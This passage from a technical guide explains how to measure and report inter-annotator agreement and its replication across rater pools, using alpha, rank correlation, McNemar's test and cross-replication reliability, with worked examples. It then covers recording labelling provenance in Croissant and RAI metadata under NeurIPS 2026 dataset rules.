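Some statisticians treat this as a defect and prefer Gwet's AC1, a measure that estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to uneven labels. For the rare posts, it gives 0.96. But the low alpha reflects a real problem with the rare label. Of the 50 posts that at least one rater called hateful, the two agreed on only ten. When one rater said "hateful", the other agreed only a third of the time. A team that wants to detect hate speech needs to know this, and neither AC1 nor the simple agreement of 96% would reveal it. Alpha alone gives a poor picture of the dataset as a whole, so the scorecard should report it together with the number of times raters used each label and the agreement on each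 label separately.

Separate figures for each category help. For the crisis tweets, alpha for the whole task was between 0.59 and 0.72 over five rounds, but for the category of missing, trapped or found people it never exceeded 0.01. Raters hardly ever chose that category, so the task produced almost no evidence about whether people can apply it consistently.

Numerical labels have a similar problem if nearly all of them are close together. For *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two people scored machine-written explanations of German fact-checks from 0 to 10. On coherence, 92% of their paired scores were within one point, yet alpha was −0.043, slightly worse than chance. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of scores. If every explanation is about equally coherent, the raters have little real difference to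 agree on. The scores may still be fine for reporting an average, but they can't show which explanations are better.

Because of this effect, the choice of items alone can raise alpha. A project that searches for likely hate speech before labelling will have more hateful posts, and usually a higher alpha, than one that labels random posts with the same raters and instructions.

### Why thresholds are disputed

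*Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020) sets 0.667 as the minimum alpha for drawing conclusions and treats data with 0.80 or more as reliable. Inel and colleagues report that values near 0.6 are usually considered acceptable. The *krippendorffsalpha* paper grades 0.4 to 0.6 as "moderate", 0.6 to 0.8 as "substantial" and anything higher as "near-perfect". An alpha of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" on this scale but too low to draw conclusions from under the 2020 guide. HateXplain's 0.46 is "moderate" on the same scale but far below the 2020 guide's minimum.

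All these figures are conventions. James traces the verbal grades to a 1977 scale and notes that not everyone accepts its thresholds. Critics object that one threshold can't suit both simple and complex tasks. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, describe a set of Japanese-to-English translations with an alpha of only 0.35. Different translations of the same sentence were clearly closer to one another than to translations of other sentences, and the overall agreement seemed acceptable. They also constructed two visibly different datasets with the same alpha. Krippendorff called 0.667 the "lowest conceivable limit", but according to Braylan and colleagues he did not expect such guidelines to apply to data like translations.

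The case for a threshold is that without one, a team can excuse any score by calling its task subjective. A reasonable compromise is to set the threshold before labelling starts and base it on the planned use. It should be high if a single rater's label will decide whether a user loses an account. For training data that combines seven labels per post, an alpha of 0.4 may be enough.

A minimum for alpha also has to allow for the margin of error. Hayes and Krippendorff use their 10,000 draws to estimate the risk that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum. The election articles had a measured alpha of 0.76, and the risk was about 1% with a minimum of 0.70 and 95% with a minimum of 0.80. That alpha would therefore be safe for a purpose that requires 0.70 but clearly inadequate for one that requires 0.80.

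### Filling in the first half

For the five posts, the entries from the first round would look like this:

| Entry | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Alpha of 0.37 | Version for unordered categories; 5 posts, 20 labels, none missing; 10 yes and 10 no; between 0.17 and 0.53 if any one post is left out |
| Variability | IQV low for 2 posts, medium for none, high for 3 | 2 options and 4 raters per post, so a medium score was impossible |
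| Raters needed | Not established by resampling; about 7 for a combined label with a reliability of 0.80 | All 4 available raters were already in use; the estimate of 7 assumes similar raters and an accurate alpha |

"Not established" is a valid entry, and more honest than the "4 raters" that the resampling procedure would have produced. The entries for stability and cross-replication reliability stay blank until someone runs the task again.

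## Repeating the task and assembling the scorecard

A margin of error around alpha shows how much the score might change with other items or other raters from the same pool. It doesn't cover raters from a different pool, because the calculation includes none of their labels. In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) had raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur choose the emotions they saw on people's faces in short videos, using the same platform and task in each city. Agreement on the label "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City, 0.12 in Budapest and 0.75 in Kuala Lumpur. A team that had hired raters only in Kuala Lumpur would have had no reason to doubt the 0.75, since it would have had labels for more than 13,000 videos and a narrow margin of error.

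A good score in each of two pools isn't enough either, because the raters in one pool may agree on different items from the raters in the other. The only way to check is to repeat the task and compare the two sets of labels item by item.

### Choosing what to repeat

*Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (Belz, 2021) borrows two definitions from metrology, the science of measurement. Repeatability is how closely results match when the conditions stay the same, and reproducibility is how closely they match when at least one known condition differs. Belz recommends measuring repeatability first, as a baseline. Any difference beyond that baseline is the effect of the new condition. The repeatability and reproducibility tests should use the same number of measurements.

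Belz's example is a neck ring in the British Museum. Seven weighings gave results from 87.2 to 92 grams, and the museum's records suggest that they differed mainly because conservators cleaned off dirt and corrosion in 1991. Without the record of that treatment, someone might have attributed the difference to the scales.

For labels, the first step is to rerun the task with new raters from the same pool, using the same task version, platform and pay. The second is to run it with one condition changed, preferably alongside the first rerun. The most useful condition to change is the one that differs most between the original labelling and the planned use, such as the raters' region for a team that wants to use American labels in Nigeria.

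Any new labels for an existing dataset are collected later than the originals. Testing the effect of region therefore takes two new rounds, one in each region, as with the rerun of HateXplain. Comparing the old labels with the new round from the original region also shows the combined effect of time and anything else that has changed since.

WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people score for similarity, shows what happens without such a plan. In the original round, published in 2001, every rater scored all the pairs. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) describes two later rounds on Mechanical Turk that limited how many pairs each person could score. The date, platform, rater pool and workload had all changed, so comparing the scores can't reveal which change made a difference. Wong and Paritosh consider the original conditions impossible to recreate.

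The same order of work suits language models. *QuAD* (2026) ran two models three times each on the same synthetic data with the same prompt. Each model ranked the responses by similarity in much the same way across runs, with correlations of 0.80 for one model and 0.94 for the other. The correlation between the models was 0.87, so switching models affected the ranking no more than rerunning the less consistent one. However, the models' scores were at different levels, and the paper concludes that absolute values from one model can't replace those from another.

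### Stability

Suppose a second pool of four raters labels the five posts from the first round:

| Post | Yes, first pool | Yes, second pool | Rank, first pool | Rank, second pool | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The second pool has the same five totals in a different order, so its alpha is again 0.37. The two rounds are equally good by that measure.

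Stability compares the combined labels. For numerical scores, including the share of raters who said yes, Inel and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if both rounds put the items in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − (6 × the sum of the squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

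Here n is the number of items. The squared differences add up to 16, so the result is 1 − 96 ÷ 120, or 0.2. Randomly ordering five posts would give a result of at least 0.2 about 39% of the time, so this is no evidence that the pools rank the posts similarly.

Rank correlation doesn't change when every item's score shifts by the same amount. If every WordSim-353 pair had scored two points lower in the second round than in the first, the correlation would still be 1. The scorecard should therefore also include each round's average score. A few items' scores can also change a lot while the correlation stays high. The original WordSim round correlates with the later ones at 0.87 and 0.84, yet the pairs "Maradona" and "football" and "Arafat" and "peace" went from high similarity scores to very low ones.

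Stability also depends heavily on how many labels the creators combine. Wong and Paritosh compared single WordSim scores from the two later rounds and found an alpha of 0.574. When they compared averages of 13 scores, alpha rose to 0.940. They recommend publishing both, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the averages that people use.

This explains a puzzling result in Inel and colleagues' video tasks. Raters who judged which organizations were relevant to a news video had an alpha of only 0.25 to 0.30, but the rounds correlated at 0.85 to 0.87. With an alpha of 0.28 and 15 raters per item, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of about 0.85. Averaging 15 labels should therefore produce correlations this high if only the individual raters changed between rounds. With three raters per item, the expected correlation between rounds is about 0.54.

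### Why a chi-square test of independence is the wrong test

For categorical labels, Inel and colleagues find each item's majority label in each round, then apply a chi-square test of independence. This tests whether the labels in the two rounds are related, which they can be without matching. If every "threat" in the first round became "insult" in the second, and every "insult" became "threat", the test would give the strongest possible result even though no label matched.

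A medical example in *Biostatistics* shows the difference with real data. A radiologist classified 187 suspected tumours as benign or malignant, first from an ordinary mammogram and then from a three-dimensional scan. The two classifications agreed for 105 tumours. Of the other 82, the radiologist called 68 malignant only on the scan and 14 only on the mammogram.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
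|---|---|---|
| Chi-square test of independence | Are the two sets of labels related at all? | 9.5 (p = 0.002) |
| McNemar's test | Did one method call more tumours malignant? | 35.6 (p < 0.0001) |
| Cohen's kappa | How far do the labels match, beyond chance? | 0.19 |

The first result would count as "stable" under Inel and colleagues' procedure. But the two methods agreed only slightly more than expected by chance, and the share of malignant diagnoses was 34.8% with one and 63.6% with the other.

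Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, argued that chi-square is not a defensible measure of agreement. In his first example, two psychologists sorted patients into three diagnoses, and the chi-square result was significant. Silveira and Siqueira (2022), in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, calculated the kappa that Cohen had left out. It was −0.092, so the psychologists agreed slightly less often than chance predicts.

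Inel and colleagues report significant results for every pair of rounds in which workers classified product reviews or crisis tweets. They conclude that the majority labels from each pair are related and do not differ significantly. The results support only the first conclusion, because the test doesn't measure differences.

The test is also less reliable with just 20 items per task. According to *A Class of Association Measures for Categorical Variables*, it tends to miss real associations when the expected count in any cell of the table is below 5. Twenty items in a three-by-three table of labels average about two per cell.

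The crisis-tweet figures are also poor evidence of stability, because they probably come from a reduced set of labels or contain an error. Their p-values fit a three-by-three table of labels, but the separate alphas for each label imply that at least six labels each won a majority on some tweet. One chi-square value is 40.70, although the maximum for 20 items and three labels is 40.

A better method is to calculate a chance-corrected agreement score from the majority labels. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) does this with alpha, taking each group's most popular answer for each item. McNemar's test is a useful addition for yes/no labels because, as *Operating with Data* explains, it takes into account that both labels belong to the same case, while the chi-square test of association does not. It uses only the items whose label changed:

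McNemar's statistic = (changes in one direction − changes in the other)² ÷ all changes

In the earlier test of new wording, 52 posts went from acceptable to abusive and 12 went the other way. McNemar's statistic is 40² ÷ 64, or 25, far more than chance would explain. For the two groups that used the old wording, with 31 changes one way and 29 the other, it is 0.07. The test can't replace an agreement score, because any number of changes cancel out if they are equally common in both directions.

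### Cross-replication reliability

Cross-replication reliability (xRR) uses the raters' individual labels instead of the combined ones. Wong and colleagues define it as:

xRR = 1 − (observed disagreement between rounds ÷ expected disagreement between rounds)

To compute the observed disagreement, the program pairs every label an item received in the first round with every label it received in the second. Each of the five posts has four labels per round, which makes 16 pairs per post and 80 in all. On post 2, three raters in the first pool said yes and three in the second said no, which gives nine disagreeing pairs. The remaining raters, one in each pool, also disagreed with each other, which brings the total to ten. The five posts have 8, 10, 8, 10 and 0 disagreeing pairs, so the observed disagreement is 36 ÷ 80, or 0.45.

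To calculate the expected disagreement, the program pairs every label from the first round with every label from the second, regardless of which post each label belongs to. Of the 20 × 20 = 400 pairs, 200 disagree, which gives 0.5. The xRR is therefore 1 − 0.45 ÷ 0.5, or 0.10.

For numerical scores, the disagreement between two labels is the square of their difference, as in alpha. If some items have fewer labels than others, the program averages the disagreement within each item, then gives more weight to the items with more labels.

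Wong and colleagues built xRR on Cohen's kappa because kappa allows the two sides to use the labels at different rates, as different pools often do. They also use kappa to measure agreement within each round, while Inel and colleagues use alpha. The two measures usually give similar results in large rounds, but the scorecard should name the one used.

#### The normalised form

An xRR of 0.10 could mean that the pools see the posts differently, or that the task is so hard that no two raters agree, whichever pool they come from. To separate these explanations, Wong and colleagues divide xRR by the agreement within the rounds:

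normalised xRR = xRR ÷ √(agreement in round 1 × agreement in round 2)

For the five posts, this is 0.10 ÷ √(0.367 × 0.367), or about 0.27. A perfect repetition should score about 1, even if agreement within each pool is low. The two pools are equally consistent internally, but they disagree with each other about which posts are abusive.

The normalised form estimates how closely the average scores of the two pools would correlate if each pool had unlimited raters. It adapts a correction that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904. Wong and colleagues compared it with Spearman's correction for 31 labels and three pairs of cities, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.99.

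Their emotion data contain all the main patterns:

| Label and cities | Agreement in each city | xRR | Normalised xRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe: Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Shame: Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.02, 0.44 | 0.21 | 2.31 |

Sadness labels from one city would work fairly well in the other. Raters in both cities found awe hard to judge, but with enough raters the two cities' average scores would be fairly similar. Contentment labels are the riskiest to reuse because raters within each city agreed reasonably well, so either dataset would look sound on its own, yet the two cities' judgments were unrelated.

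The result for shame is not a possible value for a correlation. Agreement in Mexico City was close to zero, and dividing by such a small, imprecise number makes the result very large and unreliable. This happened even though more than 22,000 videos there had two ratings.

Small samples can also push the value above 1. If the second pool had given the same totals as the first (4, 3, 2, 1 and 0), xRR would be 0.50 and the normalised form 1.36. This happens because the formula assumes that chance differences in who took part will make the two pools' totals differ somewhat, and here they would not have. A value well above 1 indicates too little data or too little agreement, not an exceptionally good repetition.

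Negative xRR values also need careful interpretation. Wong and colleagues give 0 as the theoretical minimum of xRR and attribute the −0.03 for contentment to estimation error. Their explanation is plausible for a value so close to zero, but xRR could be as low as −1 if two pools gave opposite answers to every item.

For WordSim-353, normalised xRR is more informative than xRR alone. The two recent rounds have an xRR of 0.53, which looks mediocre, but their normalised value is about 0.99, so workers on the same platform repeated the task almost perfectly. The normalised value was lower only between the original round and the later ones (0.84 and 0.81), when the date, platform, worker pool and workload had changed.

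### A filled-in scorecard

Suppose the first pool of four worked in South Africa and the second in Kenya. The first part of the scorecard describes each round:

| Entry | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 March 2026 | 9 March 2026 |
| Task version | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Rater pool | 4 Prolific workers in South Africa | 4 Prolific workers in Kenya |
| Items and labels | 5 posts; 20 labels, none missing | The same 5 posts; 20 labels, none missing |
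| Labels used | 10 yes, 10 no | 10 yes, 10 no |
| Agreement (alpha for unordered categories) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.53) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.53) |
| Posts with high variability | 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 2 and 4 |
| Raters needed for a combined reliability of 0.80 | About 7 | About 7 |

The second part compares the rounds:

| Entry | Result | Range if any one post is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Stability (Spearman's rank correlation) | 0.2 | −0.6 to 0.4 |
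| xRR | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| Normalised xRR | 0.27 | −1.20 to 0.45 |
| Chance that the other pool's rater also said yes | 55% (50% expected) | 50% to 59% |
| Chance that the other pool's rater also said no | 55% (50% expected) | 25% to 61% |
| Condition changed | Raters' region | |
| Baseline with the region unchanged | Not run | |

The lower ends of the first three ranges come from leaving out post 5, the only post on which everyone agreed. The last row matters as much as the scores, since without a second South African round, nobody can tell whether the pools differ because of their region or because any two groups of four would differ.

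#### Margins of error

A real dataset needs a 95% interval instead of the range in the last column. *SPOT* (2025), a collection of French Facebook comments, is a good model. It reports that raters agreed on 90.7% of 500 comments, with an interval of 88.3% to 93.1%.

Redrawing the items at random, as for alpha, gives too narrow an interval if the same people labelled many of them, because one careless rater can affect all those items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how many labels it takes to show that one AI model is more accurate than another. In a dataset where the same raters labelled all 20 comments in a batch, 500 labels seemed to be enough when the simulation drew raters separately for each comment, but the number rose to 2,500 when it kept the batches together.

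A program that calculates the interval for xRR should therefore draw whole raters as well as whole items. It can do so only if the raw file has a code for each rater.

#### Results by label and by group

The scorecard needs a separate agreement figure for each question that raters answered, as well as for each label. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of texts were. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When raters saw some pairs again, their scores changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement on meaning, though raters may have remembered some of their earlier answers.

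The same formulas work for groups within one round. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* treats two groups of raters as two rounds and divides each group's internal agreement by the xRR between them to get the Group Association Index. A value above 1 means members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders. For the two pools in the scorecard, the index is about 3.7. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) lists all three figures for groups defined by a single characteristic and for combinations of gender and ethnicity. Estimates for small groups have wide margins of error, and the index is useless when the xRR is close to zero.

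#### Words, numbers and total scores

Inel and colleagues summarize their nine datasets in a scorecard that uses words such as "low" and "high". The numbers are elsewhere in the paper, so somebody who copies only the scorecard could easily misread it. Product reviews, for example, are rated "high" for replicability even though their xRR is low, because it is about as low as the agreement within each round. The emotion videos are rated "low" on every measure that has an entry, so the scorecard doesn't show that some labels, such as sadness, did carry over from one city to another.

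Words such as "good" can help a hurried reader, but the scorecard should always give the number and the cut-off alongside them, especially since people disagree about what counts as good agreement.

Inel and colleagues also suggest developing a single reproducibility score. This would make datasets easier to rank, but it would combine results that call for different actions. For Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur, the average of the two agreement scores and the xRR is 0.35 for contentment and 0.33 for triumph. Ranking by this average would put contentment first, even though annotators in the two cities do not agree with each other about contentment and their normalised xRR for triumph is 0.99.

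*Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) is a precedent for keeping the measures separate. It uses QRA++, a scheme that measures repeated results differently depending on whether they are single scores, sets of scores, labels or overall findings.

### Cost and the number of rounds

Repeating a sample is usually enough to measure xRR. The project with 12,000 forum posts paid £0.90 for 20 posts, or about £9 an hour, and collected three labels per post:

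| What the team repeats | Labels | Hours of work | Pay, before platform fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 posts | 36,000 | 180 | £1,620 |
| 400 random posts, same conditions | 1,200 | 6 | £54 |
| 400 random posts, one condition changed | 1,200 | 6 | £54 |

The baseline and the changed round together cost £108, less than 7% of a full repetition. Wages vary by place. Wong and colleagues' raters earned an average of $12 an hour in Mexico City, $14 in Kuala Lumpur and $20 in Budapest. At those rates, six hours of work in each city would cost $276 in total. Translating the instructions and checking the results may well cost more than the labels.

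A random sample contains few examples of a rare label. If 2% of the posts are threats, 400 posts will include about eight. The team can add posts that the first round labelled as threats, but some of those labels will have been flukes, so fewer will be labelled as threats the second time even if nothing has changed. For these extra posts, the fair comparison is between the two new rounds.

Wong and colleagues suggest a cheaper check for someone who has inherited a dataset. A few trusted raters, such as medical specialists or the team itself, label a random sample, with at least two labels per item. If the original raters agreed with one another much more than the trusted raters do, they may have colluded or followed oversimplified guidelines. If agreement within each group is similar and the normalised xRR between them is high, the trusted raters' labels can reasonably be replaced by the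 original ones.

All of these measures need at least two rounds, but nobody has established how many are enough. Five weekly rounds of the product-review task, with the same platform, instructions and 20 reviews, had alphas of 0.41, 0.33, 0.32, 0.20 and 0.36. A team that had run only the second and third rounds would have thought that agreement hardly varies, while a team that had run only the first and fourth would have seen it fall by half.

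Inel and colleagues' resampling within each round had suggested that alpha would vary by only about 0.01 with around 90 raters, but it varied many times more between weeks. This gap may be partly because the program drew raters separately for each review, although every worker had labelled all 20. Differences between the weekly groups of workers may account for the rest.

The number of rounds also grows with the number of conditions. Testing platform, region and wording one at a time takes five rounds, two baseline and three changed, and costs £270 with samples of 400 posts. That design can't detect a wording change that matters in only one region. Covering every combination of two platforms, two regions and two wordings takes eight rounds and costs £432 without repeats.

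If money is short, a second baseline round is usually more useful than another changed condition, because every comparison depends on the baseline. Even a large set of rounds covers only the pools and dates included, so the scorecard should include the date of the last round.

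## Publishing the record in a standard format, and who requires one

A prose record is enough for someone studying one dataset, but someone comparing hundreds of datasets or tracing lineage through several generations needs software to read the records, so every file must give the same facts under the same names. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier forms of documentation for overlapping, relying on prose and not connecting to developers' tools.

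### Croissant

The main standard for publishing these records is Croissant, a format for describing machine-learning datasets. MLCommons, an engineering consortium of companies and universities, maintains it and published version 1.1 on 29 January 2026. A Croissant file is a text file that accompanies the data. It uses JSON-LD, a notation of named entries in which each name can link to a public definition, so two programs will interpret an entry such as "license" in the same way.

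MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a dataset's record to give its name, description, licence, creator, web address and publication date. The record then lists the data files and describes their contents column by column (Croissant calls a column a "field"). Several entries that later users need are optional. MLCommons recommends a version number and strongly recommends a checksum for each file of a versioned dataset, but a record without either is still valid. The only required date is the publication date, which doesn't show when people wrote the content or when raters labelled it.

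When it announced Croissant 1.1, MLCommons reported that 700,000 datasets had Croissant metadata. That count doesn't measure how much provenance the metadata includes. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle generate Croissant files automatically, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, warns authors that these sites fill in only the core entries. A dataset can therefore have a valid Croissant file with no information about its raters.

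Software can work out much of the core from the data itself. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that does this on the creators' own computer, which matters for hospital data that they aren't allowed to upload. The program calculates a checksum for every file and infers the type of each column. In a test on 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, it produced valid files for 24, and 97.9% of the column types it inferred matched those the creators had submitted. But no program can infer the raters' country or pay from a spreadsheet of labels, so the creators have to supply those facts.

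### Entities, activities and agents

Croissant 1.1 recommends the W3C's provenance model, which has three basic parts. An *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a dataset, a file, a single label or a set of instructions. An *activity* is something that happens over a period and produces or uses entities, such as a round of labelling. An *agent* is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

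Standard links connect entities, activities and agents. An entity can be derived from another entity, generated by an activity or attributed to an agent, and an activity can use an entity. In the lineage example, Dogwood's creators would have learned about Alder from a single "was derived from" link in Birch's file.

Croissant lets creators attach these links at several levels. The project with 12,000 forum posts could store the labels from each version of its task in a separate file. Version 1.2 was in use when raters labelled posts 6,001 to 9,000:

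| Level | Entity | Where it came from | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The 12,000 posts with their labels | Derived from the forum's public archive | The research team |
| File | labels-v1.2.csv | Generated by an export from the labelling website on 3 April 2026 | The team's export program |
| Field | The "label" column in that file | Generated by labelling under task version 1.2, from 23 March to 3 April 2026 | Prolific workers in South Africa |
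| Single label | "Threat", for post 6,214 | Generated at 10:14 on 25 March 2026 | Rater R017 |

The last two rows look like this in the Croissant file:

```json
{
  "@type": "cr:Field",
  "@id": "labels-v1.2/label",
  "dataType": ["sc:Text", "cr:Label"],
  "source": {
    "fileObject": { "@id": "labels-v1.2.csv" },
    "extract": { "column": "label" }
  },
  "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
    "@type": "prov:Agent",
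    "prov:label": "Prolific workers in South Africa"
  },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Round 1, task version 1.2",
    "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-03-23T09:00:00+02:00",
    "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-04-03T17:00:00+02:00",
    "prov:used": { "@id": "instructions-v1.2.pdf" }
  },
  "annotation": [
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "labels-v1.2/label/rater",
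      "dataType": "prov:Person",
      "equivalentProperty": "prov:wasAttributedTo",
      "subField": [{
        "@type": "cr:Field",
        "@id": "labels-v1.2/label/rater/code",
        "dataType": "sc:Text",
        "source": {
          "fileObject": { "@id": "labels-v1.2.csv" },
          "extract": { "column": "rater" }
        }
      }]
    },
    {
      "@type": "cr:Field",
      "@id": "labels-v1.2/label/time",
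      "dataType": "sc:DateTime",
      "equivalentProperty": "prov:generatedAtTime",
      "source": {
        "fileObject": { "@id": "labels-v1.2.csv" },
        "extract": { "column": "time" }
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The 9,000 labels stay in the data file, and the two entries under "annotation" in the Croissant file explain how to read them. The "rater" column identifies who gave the label in the same row, and the "time" column shows when. A program can then find every label that R017 gave on 25 March without any other description of the columns.

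The "used" link records the task version. It points to the instructions as a separate file, which can have its own checksum.

MLCommons' example of a single label's provenance gives each annotator's code, gender and age but no timestamp. Dataset creators should be cautious about copying it, because listing age and gender beside every label can help identify an annotator.

MLCommons notes that whoever uses a file in this format has to interpret terms from outside vocabularies, including the W3C's. A program that loads the data for training may therefore ignore every provenance link without reporting an error.

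### Where each entry goes

Croissant has an extension for documentation of the kind found in data cards, called the Responsible AI (RAI) vocabulary. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) defines 20 properties. Few of the entries that a provenance record needs have a property to themselves:

| Entry in the record | Place in the RAI vocabulary | Kind of place |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling platform | `dataAnnotationPlatform` | Own property |
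| Labels per item | `annotationsPerItem` | Own property |
| Who the raters were | `annotatorDemographics` | Own property |
| Software or models that labelled | `machineAnnotationTools` | Own property |
| Dates of data collection | `dataCollectionTimeframe` | Own property |
| Raters' region | `annotatorDemographics` | Free text, mixed with other details |
| Region of the content | `dataCollection` | Free text |
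| Instructions and label options | `dataAnnotationProtocol` | Free text |
| Agreement and other scores | `dataAnnotationAnalysis` | Free text |
| Dates of labelling | None | Use W3C terms |
| Task version | None | Use W3C terms |
| Pay and entry conditions | None | Describe them with the labelling activity |

Even the properties of the first kind hold plain text, apart from the collection dates, so "3", "three" and "3, or 5 for disputed posts" are all valid answers for labels per item. A person can understand all of them, but a program can't reliably search them for datasets with at least five labels per item.

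The scorecard fits the format least well. The `dataAnnotationAnalysis` field is for discussing disagreement and how the final labels relate to the raw ones, so it can hold an alpha of 0.37 only as part of a sentence.

Croissant's core format lets creators attach statistics to a column as numbers, each with a link to a definition. MLCommons demonstrates this with an average and a maximum. Croissant has no term for Krippendorff's alpha or cross-replication reliability, so creators would have to find or publish a definition to link to. It is simpler to save the scorecard as a small table, with one row per measurement and columns for the result, the range and the conditions, and list it among the dataset's files. Croissant can describe that table like any other, and each result stays with the conditions needed to interpret it.

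The RAI vocabulary dates from March 2024, and its version number has not kept up with the core format's. In late November 2026, MIT LCP's *RAI Metadata*, the manual for Croissant Baker, still used version 1.0. NeurIPS asks authors to use the term `rai:hasSyntheticData` to state whether their data is synthetic, but version 1.0 has no such term. Croissant Baker therefore writes the answer under its own prefix, where a search for the NeurIPS term will miss it.

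A spelling mismatch causes similar trouble. The standard Croissant software library writes `dataCollectionTimeFrame`, with a capital F, but the specification spells it `dataCollectionTimeframe`. A program that looks only for the official spelling will miss the dates even if the creators supplied them.

Some older files may also contain errors that their creators didn't make. According to MIT LCP, earlier releases of Croissant Baker read the word "false" in quotation marks as true, so if a creator had denied using synthetic data, the published file could wrongly list it as used. Those releases also dropped the text on social impact, without warning, if the creator labelled it with the name given in the program's own template. The current release stops with an error in both cases. A file can pass a format check and still contain such mistakes, so creators should read the finished file.

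Croissant Baker also can't take all the labelling information in one command. Creators enter the number of labels per item and the labelling platform as command-line options, and put activities, agents and source datasets in a separate configuration file. For a full record, they have to generate the metadata file with the command-line options, then add the information from the configuration file with another command.

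### The NeurIPS rule

The NeurIPS track for papers on evaluation and datasets already required a Croissant file with each dataset, and in 2026 it began to require RAI metadata as well. According to NeurIPS (2026), the rule covers only submissions that introduce new data, including synthetic data. Authors who test models on existing public datasets do not have to document those datasets unless they have substantially reworked them.

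There are eight required entries:

| Entry | What authors must describe |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data and uses the authors advise against |
| Biases | Groups or situations that the data over- or under-represents |
| Personal or sensitive information | Details such as age, health or political beliefs |
| Use cases | What the data measures, with evidence that it does so |
| Social impact | Possible benefits, harms and safeguards |
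| Synthetic data | Yes or no |
| Source datasets | The address of each dataset from which this one derives |
| Provenance activities | How people or programs collected, cleaned and labelled the data |

The last two entries use the W3C's terms, and the final one covers everything about the labelling. NeurIPS wants it to include the label options, the instructions, quality control, the platforms and the people involved, as well as agreement scores "where available". NeurIPS also asks for the period and geographic scope of data collection. In its form for this purpose, the *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, it also tells authors who used crowdworkers to give the prescreening criteria and the pay. If a language model suggested labels and people reviewed them, authors should describe how they combined the model's work with the reviewers'.

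An author who followed all this advice would produce most of a good provenance record. But the rule doesn't require the separate properties for platform, labels per item or rater demographics, so authors may put all the answers in one paragraph. They can also point to a section of the paper if the format can't express something. None of the eight entries requires a second round of labelling, and a team that never calculated agreement can truthfully say that no score is available.

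NeurIPS's own pages differ on what happens when RAI entries are missing. The call for papers "requests" the entries. The track's chairs write in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) that reviewers will see a flag on submissions without them. The hosting guidelines are the strictest and warn that an omission may be grounds for rejection. An invalid Croissant file or inaccessible data can lead to rejection before any review, so in practice a missing file is riskier for an author than a thin description of the raters.

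NeurIPS also runs automated checks after the deadline. These can confirm that the file is valid, the entries exist and the data loads, so they are a kind of completeness score.

### What authors reported before the rule

It is too early to judge the new rule's effect on datasets, but there is good evidence of what authors used to leave out. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for the ten core entries and the 20 RAI properties in 602 papers, mostly about popular datasets on Hugging Face. A language model filled in the entries from each paper in January 2026, before the rule took effect. For 102 of the papers, at least three people checked every entry.

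| Information | Share of 102 human-checked papers | Share of 500 papers read only by the model | Separate entry required by NeurIPS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Limitations | 95% | 90% | Yes |
| Labelling method | 93% | 85% | No |
| Biases | 74% | 49% | Yes |
| Analysis of the labels | 67% | 43% | No |
| Social impact | 66% | 42% | Yes |
| Labels per item | 57% | 41% | No |
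| Rater demographics | 43% | 30% | No |
| Labelling platform | 34% | 34% | No |
| Personal or sensitive information | 30% | 26% | Yes |
| Dates of data collection | 26% | 21% | No |

Most of the human-checked papers already covered the RAI properties that NeurIPS made compulsory, except for sensitive information. Far fewer papers gave the facts that would help someone repeat the labelling, such as the platform and the number of labels per item, and authors can now include these facts in a general description.

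These percentages describe papers, not Croissant files. A missing entry is not always a fault, because a dataset without human labels, for example, has no labelling platform to report. Information missing from a paper may also be elsewhere. Only 24% of the human-checked papers stated a licence, but authors often give it on the download page instead.

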